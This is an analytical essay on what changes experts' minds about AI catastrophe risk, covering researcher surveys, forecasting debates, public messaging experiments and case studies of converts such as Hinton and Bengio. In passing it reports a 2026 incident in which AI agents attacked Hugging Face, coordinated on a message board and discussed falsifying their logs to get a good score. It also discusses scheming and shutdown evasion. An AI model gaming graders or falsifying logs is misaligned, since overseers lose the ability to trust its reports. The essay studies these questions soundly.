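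LeCun is right about the sandboxes, and a better one would probably have stopped this attack. But nobody asked the agents to set up a message board or falsify their logs. They did so to get a good score, as one would expect from Wiener's bottle factory. The incident also counts against LeCun's 2019 answer to Russell. The agents had a limited task, but they still had reason to protect themselves after finding the answers, because the grader had yet to check their work.

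Higgins's suspicion of the companies is reasonable, since a frightening product can also seem impressive. His suspicion applies less well to the reports that persuaded Roose and Gans, because outsiders wrote one of them and the story embarrassed OpenAI. A more serious problem with the evidence is that METR had to rely on logs that the agents had discussed altering.

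## Surveys and experiments on what changes minds about AI risk

Biographers and journalists seek out people who changed their minds. Thousands of researchers tried ChatGPT in the same winter as Hinton and Bengio, and few of those who were not alarmed left as clear a record of it as LeCun did. Unless someone counts them, nobody can say how often a capable program or a good argument changes an expert's mind. Interviews, surveys and experiments include people who did not change their minds, but usually follow participants for only minutes or weeks.

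### Interviews with 97 researchers

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT, Vael Gates, then at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and found the other five through recommendations. In the interviews, Gates presented the arguments that a very capable machine may pursue something its makers did not want, and that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to protect itself and gather resources.

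The researchers were split on both. Those who rejected them often expected designers to choose a better goal, or people to catch the fault in time, much as LeCun had told Russell in 2019. Five to six months later, 51 per cent of those who answered a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

That is a lot for one conversation, and few studies of opinion about AI wait so long to follow up. But the researchers were judging their own change of mind and reporting it to Gates, who had tried to bring it about. A "lasting effect" could also mean that someone had thought the argument through and become more confident it was wrong. The study also had no control group of researchers who had talked to Gates about something else. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates later looked for signs, such as demographic details, of which researchers a conversation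 would affect, but called this "a messy process" and gave up on publishing the details of the analysis.

### Knowing the arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked into whether sceptical researchers had simply not met the arguments before. He used 42 of Gates's transcripts to write the questions, turning common objections into statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". He emailed these to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 experts (about 10 per cent) replied.

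He also asked how well they knew certain terms. Only 21 per cent had a fair knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the name for the second of Gates's arguments. Among people who knew "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising machines more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement.

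His figures support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so knowledge of the term accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. Worry about AI could also have led people to read about it and learn the term. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the study, and they would naturally both know the terms and be worried. People can also accept the idea without knowing the term well. Although 63 per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation.

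Field's reading test gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. He randomly gave each expert one of four short texts: Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", part of Joy's 2000 essay, part of a 2024 forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article on AI misuse that did not mention extinction. The experts rated the nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned, but Field found no significant effect from any text. One participant complained that a forecast based on growth in computing power repeated Kurzweil's mistake of expecting human-level intelligence once chips had enough transistors.

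The test was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Their answers on the five-point scale typically varied by about 1.2 points, so the difference between two groups' averages has a margin of error of roughly

2 × 1.2 × √(2 ÷ 22) ≈ 0.7 points.

Comparing each person's answers before and after narrows the uncertainty, but Field could still have missed a real shift of a quarter of a point. He can conclude that a few minutes with Joy or Russell does not greatly change the average expert's views.

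Some people also know the arguments well and reject them. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* is based on interviews with 22 members of the effective altruism movement, where the danger from AI is a standard topic. All of them doubted either that AI could cause extinction or that the subject deserved so much attention. The interviewer accepted only doubters, so the interviews cannot show how common such doubts are.

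### The field before and after ChatGPT

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed authors from the main AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2022 and 2023 surveys are especially useful here because ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between them. In 2022 the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. VentureBeat reported that the date was 2047 in the October 2023 survey. But the median researcher put the chance of human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of power, at 5 per cent in both years.

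After a demonstration that the whole field had seen, the predicted date moved by 13 years, but the typical estimate of the danger did not change. The two results are consistent, because most respondents were asked about the danger without any time limit, and expecting machines to arrive sooner is not in itself a reason to think them more dangerous. Hinton's date also changed much more than his doubts about control.

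However, the two waves cannot show how many individuals changed their minds. AI Impacts did not follow the same people, and in 2023 it recruited from twice as many conferences. The median could also have stayed steady while equal numbers of people moved up and down. The mean in 2023 was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median, so a minority must have given very high figures.

The response rate is another problem. AI Impacts reached 18,459 working addresses in 2023 and got 2,778 replies, or 15 per cent. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, read the questions and declined to answer. He objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many were written from the point of view of people who expect doom. If many sceptics did the same, the survey overstates concern. The share of respondents who put the danger above 10 per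 cent also varied with the wording of the question, from 41.2 to 51.4 per cent, IFLScience reported.

When other surveyors asked AI researchers an open-ended question about what worried them most about AI, only 3 per cent gave priority to existential risks. This is compatible with the 5 per cent estimate, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about fraud or unemployment. But it suggests that most researchers give the 5 per cent figure when asked, without much of the kind of fear that made Hinton leave Google.

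### Eight weeks of argument

Five minutes of reading is a poor test of an argument, and people who spend weeks on it might respond differently. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this at the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023, and reported the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 sceptics, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent, and 11 concerned people, mostly AI safety researchers. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting world events. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned participants.

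The work went like this:

1. The sceptics read a set of essays making the case for concern.
2. Everyone gave a probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.
3. For eight weeks they argued on a private forum. Every two weeks each of them had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarize that person's view.
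4. Together they looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds.
5. They gave their probabilities again.

Sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and their median estimate of the risk from AI rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Concerned participants spent a median of 31 hours, and their median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4, and only one to a better understanding of a disputed fact, how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

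Misunderstanding does not explain this, because by the end each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong together, that killing everyone is hard, and that long theoretical arguments are a bad guide without real examples. The concerned group thought that more intelligent species often wipe out less intelligent ones, and trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did.

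Much of the disagreement between the two groups was about timing, and their forecasts were closer over a longer period. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes short of extinction, such as a halving of the population, the median estimates were 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

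The study's 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so its results can't show how the average expert would respond to eight weeks of debate. It also had no comparison group, so it is unknown whether the concerned participants' estimates of the risk would have fallen by the same amount without the debate, though the excitement over GPT-4 makes that quite likely. Still, opponents who work together often fail to convert each other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had run joint studies with their rivals. About 34 per cent reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent gave answers too complicated to classify.

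### What they said would move them

The search for decisive events produced about 250 ideas. For the 33 most promising, participants estimated how likely the event was by 2030 and how great they would consider the danger if it happened. The table gives medians for some of these events and for two that participants also considered at greater length. The concerned started at 25 per cent and the sceptics at 0.10 per cent.

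| Event by 2030 | Chance of it (concerned / sceptics) | Danger if it happens: concerned | Danger if it happens: sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown in the wild | 25% / 1% | 25% | 1.0% |
| Two AI disasters, the second killing more people | 5% / 0.25% | 17% | 1.3% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
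| Two major powers at war for a year or more | 11.5% / 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the danger | 20% / 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% | 1.0% |

The sceptics said they would raise their estimate of the risk at least tenfold if an AI did something dangerous, but that greater capability alone would hardly change it. They had underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. By their own account, a mistake like this would not have made them much more worried.

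The first event in the table would barely move the concerned group, because they already half expect it. If evaluators find nothing of the kind by 2030, the concerned would be slightly reassured. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, and this was one of the best questions they found. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 was closer to what the sceptics had in mind than anything available in 2023, although breaking into a company's computers falls short of the three abilities the question required.

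Each side would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. The sceptics would raise their own estimate to 1 per cent if the median superforecaster's reached 5 per cent, but would not change it if leading safety researchers became much less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this was probably because participants trusted their peers to have seen something new, though they may simply have deferred to them. Either way, a famous conversion probably persuades people who already regard the convert as one of their own, so Hinton's would count for more with neural network researchers than with professional forecasters.

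However, participants' statements about what they would think in 2030 are unreliable, because their answers changed a lot within a couple of months. They considered the two AI disasters twice, in slightly different wording, first for about ten minutes and then for about an hour. The first time, the median concerned participant said the danger would be 37 per cent if the disasters happened, and the second time 17 per cent. In the first answer, participants took the disasters as proof that the machines are dangerous, and in the second they perhaps allowed for governments responding in time.

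### Messages for the public

Experiments on the general public have far larger samples. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophe, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. Present harms worried participants much more than catastrophe throughout. Because participants were randomly assigned, the headlines clearly caused the difference, but a change in answers given right after reading headlines is far short of a conversion.

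AI Impacts tested arguments about AI risk on about 570 people. When the arguments came with counterarguments, more people lowered their estimate of the danger than raised it. Without counterarguments, estimates rose by 1.3 per cent on average, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary of the results. The estimates, and how much they changed, also depended on whether people answered by typing, moving a slider or pressing a button, so an effect of about one point is hard to interpret.

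Asking people directly whether their views have changed makes outreach look much more effective. In the pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, participants spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risk, and 79 per cent then said they were more concerned, but the expected answer to such a question is obvious.

Campaigners have lately been more interested in what gets people to act than in what they believe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that talk of jobs and children mobilized them better than talk of extinction. The lead authors work for a campaigning foundation. That does not make the finding wrong, but the finding concerns which message to use and has little bearing on which is true. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the commercial research firm Engagious, is similar.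 The firm dropped a weak argument after its first round and replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. Respondents also disbelieved many of the optimists' promises about health. Such tests measure how people respond to a message, and someone can approve of a message without changing their mind.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied something closer to a real attempt at conversion. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then discussed it with Greg Kestin, a Harvard educator, who raised objections. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the danger if companies carried on largely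 unimpeded rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

| Knowledge of the arguments beforehand | People | Went up | Went down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The event had no control group, one of the two investigators was the speaker, and people who have just heard a talk may feel they ought to agree with it. The audience had also chosen to attend, and its starting estimate was about 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the typical AI researcher. But politeness alone probably doesn't explain the pattern in the table, because newcomers would have to be much politer than experts. The simplest explanation is that an argument changes people's minds most the first time they hear it properly. That would also help to explain why Field's experts and the sceptical forecasters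 changed their views so little, and it fits Bengio, who had known the argument for years when ChatGPT appeared.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have compared an argument with a demonstration directly. Field's study used only written texts. The AI Impacts surveys were run before and after ChatGPT's release, but the months after the release were also full of open letters and interviews, so the effects of the new programs and the publicity are hard to separate. The sceptical forecasters said that demonstrations would shift their views where arguments had not, but nobody has tested that prediction.

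The experiment is easy to describe. Investigators would randomly show people an argument, a demonstration such as the logs of an agent cheating on a test, both, or neither, and ask them again months later. Doing it with experts is harder, because there are not enough of them. If people's estimates of the danger typically vary by 25 points, the smallest difference between two groups of *n* people that the experiment would reliably detect is about

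25 × √(16 ÷ *n*).

If all 2,778 respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey took part, each of the four groups would have about 694 people, and the smallest detectable difference would be 3.8 points. An effect as small as the one AI Impacts found among the public would go undetected.

Even a much larger experiment would miss people like Hinton and Bengio. If one researcher in 500 has a change of mind as drastic as theirs, a sample of 111 has an 80 per cent chance of containing none. A survey that did include one would record only a higher number in an anonymous column, not whether that researcher resigned or still held the new view three years later.

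## Arguments and demonstrations compared as triggers

Nobody has run an experiment comparing arguments with demonstrations, so the cases are the best evidence on which changes minds. The table begins with the conversions least influenced by a new machine. De Garis comes last, for comparison, because he has no earlier, calmer view on record.

| Case | Trigger | Had a machine done something new? | Was the argument available earlier? | What he did next | Who met the same trigger unmoved |
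| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wiener, 1945 | Atomic bombing of Japan | No computer had | In part | Refused military work, warned unions | Von Neumann, who kept working on weapons |
| Yudkowsky, 2000–2002 | A flaw in his own reasoning | No | In part, from Good | Turned his institute to the control problem | Nobody on record |
| Good, by 1998 | Probably reflection on rivalry between states | No | Yes, in print by 1966 | Wrote one short note | Nobody on record |
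| Joy, 1998–2000 | Forecasts, and news about chips | No | Yes | Published a warning, proposed relinquishment | Hillis |
| Russell, by 2013 | Arguments, and the speed of the field | To some extent | Yes, partly in his own textbook | Began research on machines that defer to people | LeCun, in 2019 |
| Wiener, 1959 | Samuel's checkers program, in part | Yes | Yes, in his own draft of 1949 | Lectured, then wrote a book | Samuel |
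| Weizenbaum, 1966–1976 | How people treated ELIZA | Yes | In part, from Wiener | Wrote a book against some uses of computers | Colby |
| Hofstadter, 2023 | Fluent language models | Yes | Yes, he had heard it in 2000 | Gave interviews | LeCun |
| Hinton, 2023 | PaLM's jokes, and the pooling of knowledge by copies | Yes | Yes, he had voiced it in 2015 | Left Google, campaigned | LeCun |
| Bengio, 2022–2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Yes | Yes, he knew it by 2019 | Signed the call for a pause, founded LawZero | LeCun |
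| Gans and (partly) Roose, 2026 | Reports on the Hugging Face attack | Yes | Yes | Said in print that they had changed their minds | LeCun |
| De Garis | None found | No | Yes, in his own paper of 1989 | Went on building | Not applicable |

In six of the eleven rows above de Garis, the conversion followed something new that a machine did. In nearly all eleven, most of the argument had been available for years, and some of the converts had already stated it themselves. The last column has gaps because Good and Yudkowsky seem to have changed their minds by thinking, and other people cannot encounter that kind of trigger.

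### Whether demonstrations supply only the date

Hinton and Bengio both knew the argument about losing control of AI long before they acted on it. One explanation is that arguments give people the reason to convert, and demonstrations only convince them that the danger is near. Gans fits this explanation best, because he had said in advance that he would wait for evidence of harm.

Three people don't fit the pattern in which arguments give reasons for concern and demonstrations change estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. Weizenbaum's concern came partly from how people used ELIZA, which gave him no information about when better programs would arrive. Language models overturned Hofstadter's theory that thought needs loops, so a demonstration changed his reasoning too. Joy got his date from news about chips, not from a demonstration.

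Besides giving people a reason for concern or a date to expect, a demonstration can make the danger feel real. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on the danger, described his own case in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). When he first heard about it in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He came to take the argument seriously and worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, but the danger never felt real to him. One night in the office kitchen, he asked someone how to picture an AI killing everyone, and the answer was "whirling knives".

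Carlsmith expected language models to improve quickly, but when he tried the new ones he was still surprised "at a gut level", as if part of him had never believed his own forecast. He compared this to a recruit who says before a war that the trenches will be unpleasant and that some of his friends will die, but does not really expect either.

This probably describes Bengio better than the simple explanation does. He knew the argument and could have worked out that his date was uncertain, but he didn't feel that the argument applied to him.

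### Whether experts ignore machines that do not exist yet

A second explanation is that arguments about machines that don't exist yet rarely move experts. Bengio did not take up the argument in 2019, Russell's colleagues showed little interest in the 1990s, and reading a few pages by Joy or Russell made no measurable difference to the researchers in Field's study. But Good, Joy, Yudkowsky and Russell all changed their minds about machines that nobody had built.

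Those four cases do not refute the explanation, because "rarely" describes a rate and the table lists only people who changed their minds. If 2,000 researchers had met the argument before 2012 and four had been persuaded, the rate would be one in 500. The four are also an unusual group of experts. Joy's expertise was in processors and operating systems, Yudkowsky was self-taught, and Good had written about the danger from the start. That leaves Russell as the one clear case of an established AI researcher who had considered the question open and became alarmed because of an argument, and even he mentioned how fast the field was moving.

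So the explanation may well be right about most experts, but it doesn't account for these four exceptions. It also doesn't easily explain the results of Gates's interviews, after which about half of those who answered the follow-up reported a lasting effect from a single conversation.

### Age, conscience and freedom to speak

Hinton told a reporter about his doubts in 2015 and gave CBS his first grim answer about AI while he still worked at Google. His situation, which people often use to explain him, therefore accounts for how loudly he spoke but not for what he believed. He was 75 and famous, and he left Google to speak more freely, according to Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans*.

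Career stage doesn't separate the other cases any better. Yudkowsky was 23 when he gave up his first plan, and Good was 81 when he wrote his note. Joy and Hillis are less than two years apart in age, and LeCun is less than four years older than Bengio. Joy published his essay while he was chief scientist of Sun, and Bengio, a professor, had no employer to leave.

If a job were keeping someone from voicing worry about AI, that person should voice it after leaving. Samuel retired from IBM in 1966 and was still complaining about Wiener's obsession in 1981. LeCun left Meta, and in October 2026 Forlini quoted him as having "zero concerns" about human extinction. Neither case is conclusive, and LeCun now runs a company built on the idea that language models are the wrong approach. But both men had fewer reasons to keep quiet than before, and neither changed his position.

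LeCun explains the other side the same way. According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, he blames the influence of effective altruism for an exaggerated sense of danger, and worries that large companies will use the fear to shape regulation against newcomers. He may be right about the companies. If someone gains from a belief, that is a reason to check it more carefully, but it doesn't settle whether the belief is true.

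Conscience looks like a more promising explanation, given Wiener's letters and Weizenbaum's book, but the main evidence of a stronger conscience is the conversion it is supposed to explain.

Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that researchers are prone to motivated cognition, in which "we don't even allow certain thoughts to arise" if they threaten our picture of ourselves. By his account, this lasted until he thought about his children's future. This is a plausible reason for the delay between 2019 and 2023. But he also told Goldman that he began to understand the possibility of catastrophe roughly three years earlier, which is hard to reconcile with his 2019 exchange with LeCun, so he probably remembers the change as neater than it was.

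### One belief short

Samuel, Hillis and LeCun accepted the facts that worried other people but did not share their concern. Samuel agreed that his program had beaten him but denied that it had aims of its own. Hillis accepted much of Kurzweil's forecast and was not troubled by it. LeCun acknowledges how well language models talk, but doubts that they are close to human ability or that engineers would miss a serious fault.

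Each convert seems to have lacked only one of the beliefs that would have alarmed him. Joy already distrusted engineers and feared self-copying technologies, and was calm only because he expected chips to stop improving. Yudkowsky already expected an intelligence explosion but thought a superior mind would be good. Hinton already doubted that people could control a machine cleverer than themselves but thought it was fifty years away. An argument can supply the missing belief as well as a demonstration can, but neither will persuade someone who lacks several.

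This is easy to say afterwards, when everyone knows which belief gave way. Only Gans named his in advance.

People can also agree on a fact and draw opposite conclusions from it. Hillis told Joy that change would come gradually and that people would get used to it. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun similarly said that AI develops step by step in many fields, so no superhuman machine can suddenly appear and rule humanity, according to Park (2026) on the Korean site iNews24. Bengio fears this gradual change. He told the Public Policy Forum, a Canadian think tank, about a "boiling frog scenario" in which people get used to each change and never react. He hopes for a "Goldilocks accident", large enough to wake people up but too small to seriously damage infrastructure or institutions.

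Gradual change is reassuring only if people respond to the early warnings. The attack on Hugging Face was about the size of accident Bengio described. It alarmed Gans and Roose but did not change LeCun's position.

Some people who remain unconvinced may also be responding to only one of the arguments. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and therefore dismiss the whole danger. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the danger lies in the power such a system would give to anyone, and in how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to develop. This is close to Joy's fear of one angry person with the right knowledge, and a better sandbox would not address it.

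### Was 2023 different?

Six people converted between 1945 and 2013, roughly one every eleven years, whereas Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter went public within a few months of one another. Part of the difference in pace is that anybody with a browser could try ChatGPT, while few people ever used ELIZA or played Samuel's checkers program. Far more reporters were also asking scientists about AI in the ChatGPT era.

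Individuals did not change their minds any faster than before. Wiener took a little over nine weeks to go from cheerful recruiting on 11 August 1945 to his "acute attack of conscience" on 16 October, while Bengio took a winter and much of a spring.

Programs had triggered concern about AI before, as ELIZA did in the 1960s. By 2023, however, programs resembled the machines in Good's and Russell's arguments, which could do anything a person can do, far more closely. A program that can discuss almost any subject is much nearer to that than one that plays checkers.

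No AI system in 2023 had actually escaped its developers' control, so Hinton and Bengio still needed an argument to conclude that capable systems were dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face three years later was a different kind of evidence. It was the first demonstration that bore directly on whether people can keep control of AI, which is the part of the argument that Samuel and LeCun had rejected.

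### How thinking alone can change a probability

Good explained how someone can rationally change his mind without learning any new facts. Textbook probability describes a reasoner who sees at once everything that follows from what he knows, but real people take time to work it out, and their probabilities change as they do. Good wrote about this as dynamic probability and illustrated it with chess. A player who studies a position for ten minutes may go from thinking it even to thinking it lost, though no piece has moved.

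A simpler example comes from arithmetic. Suppose a woman has to estimate quickly how likely it is that 1,001 is prime. She sees at a glance that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it. A little over half of the numbers near a thousand that pass those three tests are prime, so 54 per cent is a fair estimate. Then she divides by 7, gets exactly 143, and lowers her estimate to zero, even though the division told her nothing that was not already contained in the number.

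Yudkowsky changed his mind through reasoning alone, by working out more of what his own assumptions implied. Good's conversion was probably similar.

Few people change their views because of arguments or demonstrations alone. In *How my views on AI have changed over the last 1.5 years*, a safety researcher ranks what changed his own views, putting research experience first, then reading, then talking to people in Berkeley, and thinking things through last.

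Thinking can also go wrong. How far a good argument should move someone depends on how often bad arguments fool her. Suppose she gives a claim a 1 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, an able advocate will have an argument she cannot fault 80 per cent of the time. If it is false, he will still have one 20 per cent of the time, because she misses some flaws. On hearing such an argument, she should move to

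(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 4 per cent.

If she misses flaws only 2 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 29 per cent. A conversion by argument is therefore about as reliable as the convert's record at spotting bad arguments, and Yudkowsky had already accepted a bad one.

### Predictable updating

Carlsmith's essay is about people who say they will worry when they see something worrying. He thinks many of them can already guess that they will see it.

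Suppose someone thinks it is a coin flip whether, after the next impressive AI system, he will put the risk of catastrophe at 30 per cent. In the other half of cases his estimate could at most fall to zero. His estimate today should be the average of where he expects to end up, so it has to be at least

0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15 per cent.

If he says 2 per cent today, he has made a mistake somewhere. In general, nobody should think there is more than a one in *x* chance of his estimate ever reaching *x* times its current value. Someone at 1 per cent should see at most a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching 10 per cent.

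This does not mean that nobody can predict the direction of a change. In Carlsmith's main example, a man is 80 per cent sure that GPT-6, then years away, will be "scary smart". If it is, he will put the chance of doom at 50 per cent, and if it isn't, at 10. His estimate now should be

0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 per cent.

He will probably go up by 8 points, but there is a one in five chance that he will go down by 32. These balance exactly, so he has no reason to adjust his estimate in advance. The same is true of the woman testing numbers for primes. If she tests 1,009 instead of 1,001, dividing by 7 leaves a remainder, and her confidence that the number is prime rises from 54 to 63 per cent. She could have foreseen that a rise was likely, but the small chance of a fall to zero balanced it.

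Carlsmith worries about a different man, who does not imagine the future system vividly. This man puts the probability of doom at 20 per cent if the system is scary smart and 10 per cent if it isn't. He thinks it is 80 per cent likely to be scary smart, so his overall estimate is 18 per cent. Then he meets the system and jumps to 50 per cent. If he had agreed beforehand to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom, he would now think the ticket worth $50.

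Carlsmith made this mistake himself in a 2021 report, which put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent and the chance of sufficiently advanced systems by then at 65 per cent. Together, these estimates implied that if he saw such systems, he would be about 92 per cent sure that no catastrophe would follow. He soon realized he would be far more frightened than that, and more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

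Some people who expect to be safe are an exception. For example, the passengers on a boat might think there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10 per cent chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them. Their risk of death is then 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile down the river will mark it as safe. There is an 80 per cent chance that they will find no sign, and the risk will then rise to 10 per cent, though they will still probably live. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably harmless can expect to grow more worried in the same way, but with these numbers only from 8 to 10 per cent. If his estimate jumps to 50 per cent when he learns that advanced AI is coming, his earlier estimate was wrong, because he already expected that news.

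The rule separates two kinds of conversion that look the same from outside. Hinton had expected human-level machines after 2070, so PaLM and the chatbots surprised him, and a large change of view was reasonable. A researcher who had followed the steady growth of language models and expected something like ChatGPT by 2023 had no such reason for a large change. If he was alarmed anyway, he was correcting an old misjudgement. His new view may well be right, but his change of mind is evidence more about him than about the machines.

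Deferring to a later self makes sense only if seeing the thing up close improves one's judgement. Someone afraid of flying knows that he will feel sure of a crash once he is on the plane, but he should not raise his estimate for that reason. Carlsmith also admits that his own worry swings from day to day. A reader of his essay calculated that someone with consistent estimates can assign a probability of at most half a per cent to swinging between 20 and 30 per cent ten times in a row. Nor should anyone keep a low estimate just because he gave one last year. Carlsmith thinks embarrassment and status are the bigger obstacles to changing one's mind.

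Writing down expectations in advance makes it easier to check what someone learned from a demonstration. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a post prompted by Carlsmith's essay, lists forecasts for the coming year and how its author should change his views if they turn out wrong. If Bengio had done that in 2019, it would be much easier to say what he learned from ChatGPT.

### What a convert's word adds

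When a convert publishes his reasons, readers can weigh them directly. A reader who accepts Hinton's argument about pooled knowledge and then gives it extra weight because Hinton is famous has counted much of the same evidence twice. The conversion itself is further evidence when the convert knows something he cannot easily pass on, as Wiener did after seeing from the inside how a government treats inventors. Long experience can also give someone this kind of knowledge, so a person who has trained neural networks for forty years may be right to find one uncanny without being able to prove it.

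Several converts are stronger evidence than one only if each has judged separately. Suppose a reader thinks the danger is 5 per cent likely to be real, and that each independent convert should triple the odds. Three independent converts multiply the odds by 27, which raises the probability to 59 per cent. If all three are repeating one source, the odds only triple, and the probability should rise to about 14 per cent.

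The actual converts lie somewhere in between, closer to the lower figure, because many of them influenced one another. Vinge quoted Good, and Yudkowsky learned from Vinge. Russell quoted Good and Wiener, and his textbook referred readers to Yudkowsky. Bengio got the argument about self-protection from Russell, and Hinton had discussed control with Bostrom. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) quotes a complaint by members of the United States Congress that findings in AI safety research "are often self-referential". The demonstrations add little independent evidence, because Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter were looking at much the same programs. LeCun knew as much and saw the same things but did not convert, so he counts as evidence on the other side.

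The public also hears about some changes of mind far more than others. Suppose that in one year, 20 researchers in a field become much more worried and 20 become much less worried. If reporters cover half of the first group and one person in the second, readers will hear of ten researchers becoming alarmed and one becoming calmer, even though overall concern in the field has not changed. These numbers are invented, but a bias in this direction is plausible, because scientists who come to fear their own inventions make news, while those who remain unworried do so mainly when they are as prominent as Yann LeCun.

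The same selection effect applies to the cases in the table. They are there because the converts were famous, founded something, or were sought out by a writer such as Barrat. Good's note was nearly lost. An engineer who was alarmed by ELIZA and told only his wife, or who read Joy in 2000, worried for a year and went back to work, would have left no record.

### Moves towards calm

People do move the other way, though mostly on internet forums where few outsiders see it. The best documented is Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had written two papers on why machines might tend to seek power. He recalls that his "suspension of disbelief snapped" while he was reading Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect disaster. In the 2024 essay he took apart an argument that he thought had misled the field, and Carlsmith was its best-known advocate:

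1. A scheming AI, one that behaves well in training so that it can gain power later, could have almost any long-term goal.
2. An AI that behaves well for other reasons must have fairly specific goals.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, and training will probably produce one.

Turner, quoting Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn arithmetic. There are about 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits. A network trains on a small share of them, and nearly every possible way of answering the rest is wrong. Yet networks learn to add pairs they have never seen, so counting the possibilities does not show which one training will produce.

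This is a good reply. It removes one reason to fear scheming but, as Turner said himself, does not show that scheming is unlikely. He also excluded machines that people deliberately train to act on their own, and agreed with a reader that such training could be a very bad idea. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were much closer to the kind he excluded, so the attack does not refute him, but his reassurance applies to a smaller share of AI in 2026 than it did when he wrote. His case also counts against the idea that arguments about machines that do not yet exist rarely change experts' minds, since one such argument made him less worried.

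The other accounts are slighter. In *My AI vibes are shifting*, Young lowered his estimate from about 5 per cent to about 1, and warned readers that he had written the post in half an hour. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* describes a reader whom Bostrom's book convinced, until the physicist David Deutsch's theory of knowledge changed their mind. In *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, a former believer blames, among other things, wanting "cosmic significance" when their skills already brought them money and respect. This is motivated cognition too, though Bengio's led him away from concern about AI. *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years* gives more ordinary grounds for hope, such as growth from perhaps 20 full-time safety researchers in 2018 to several hundred or more.

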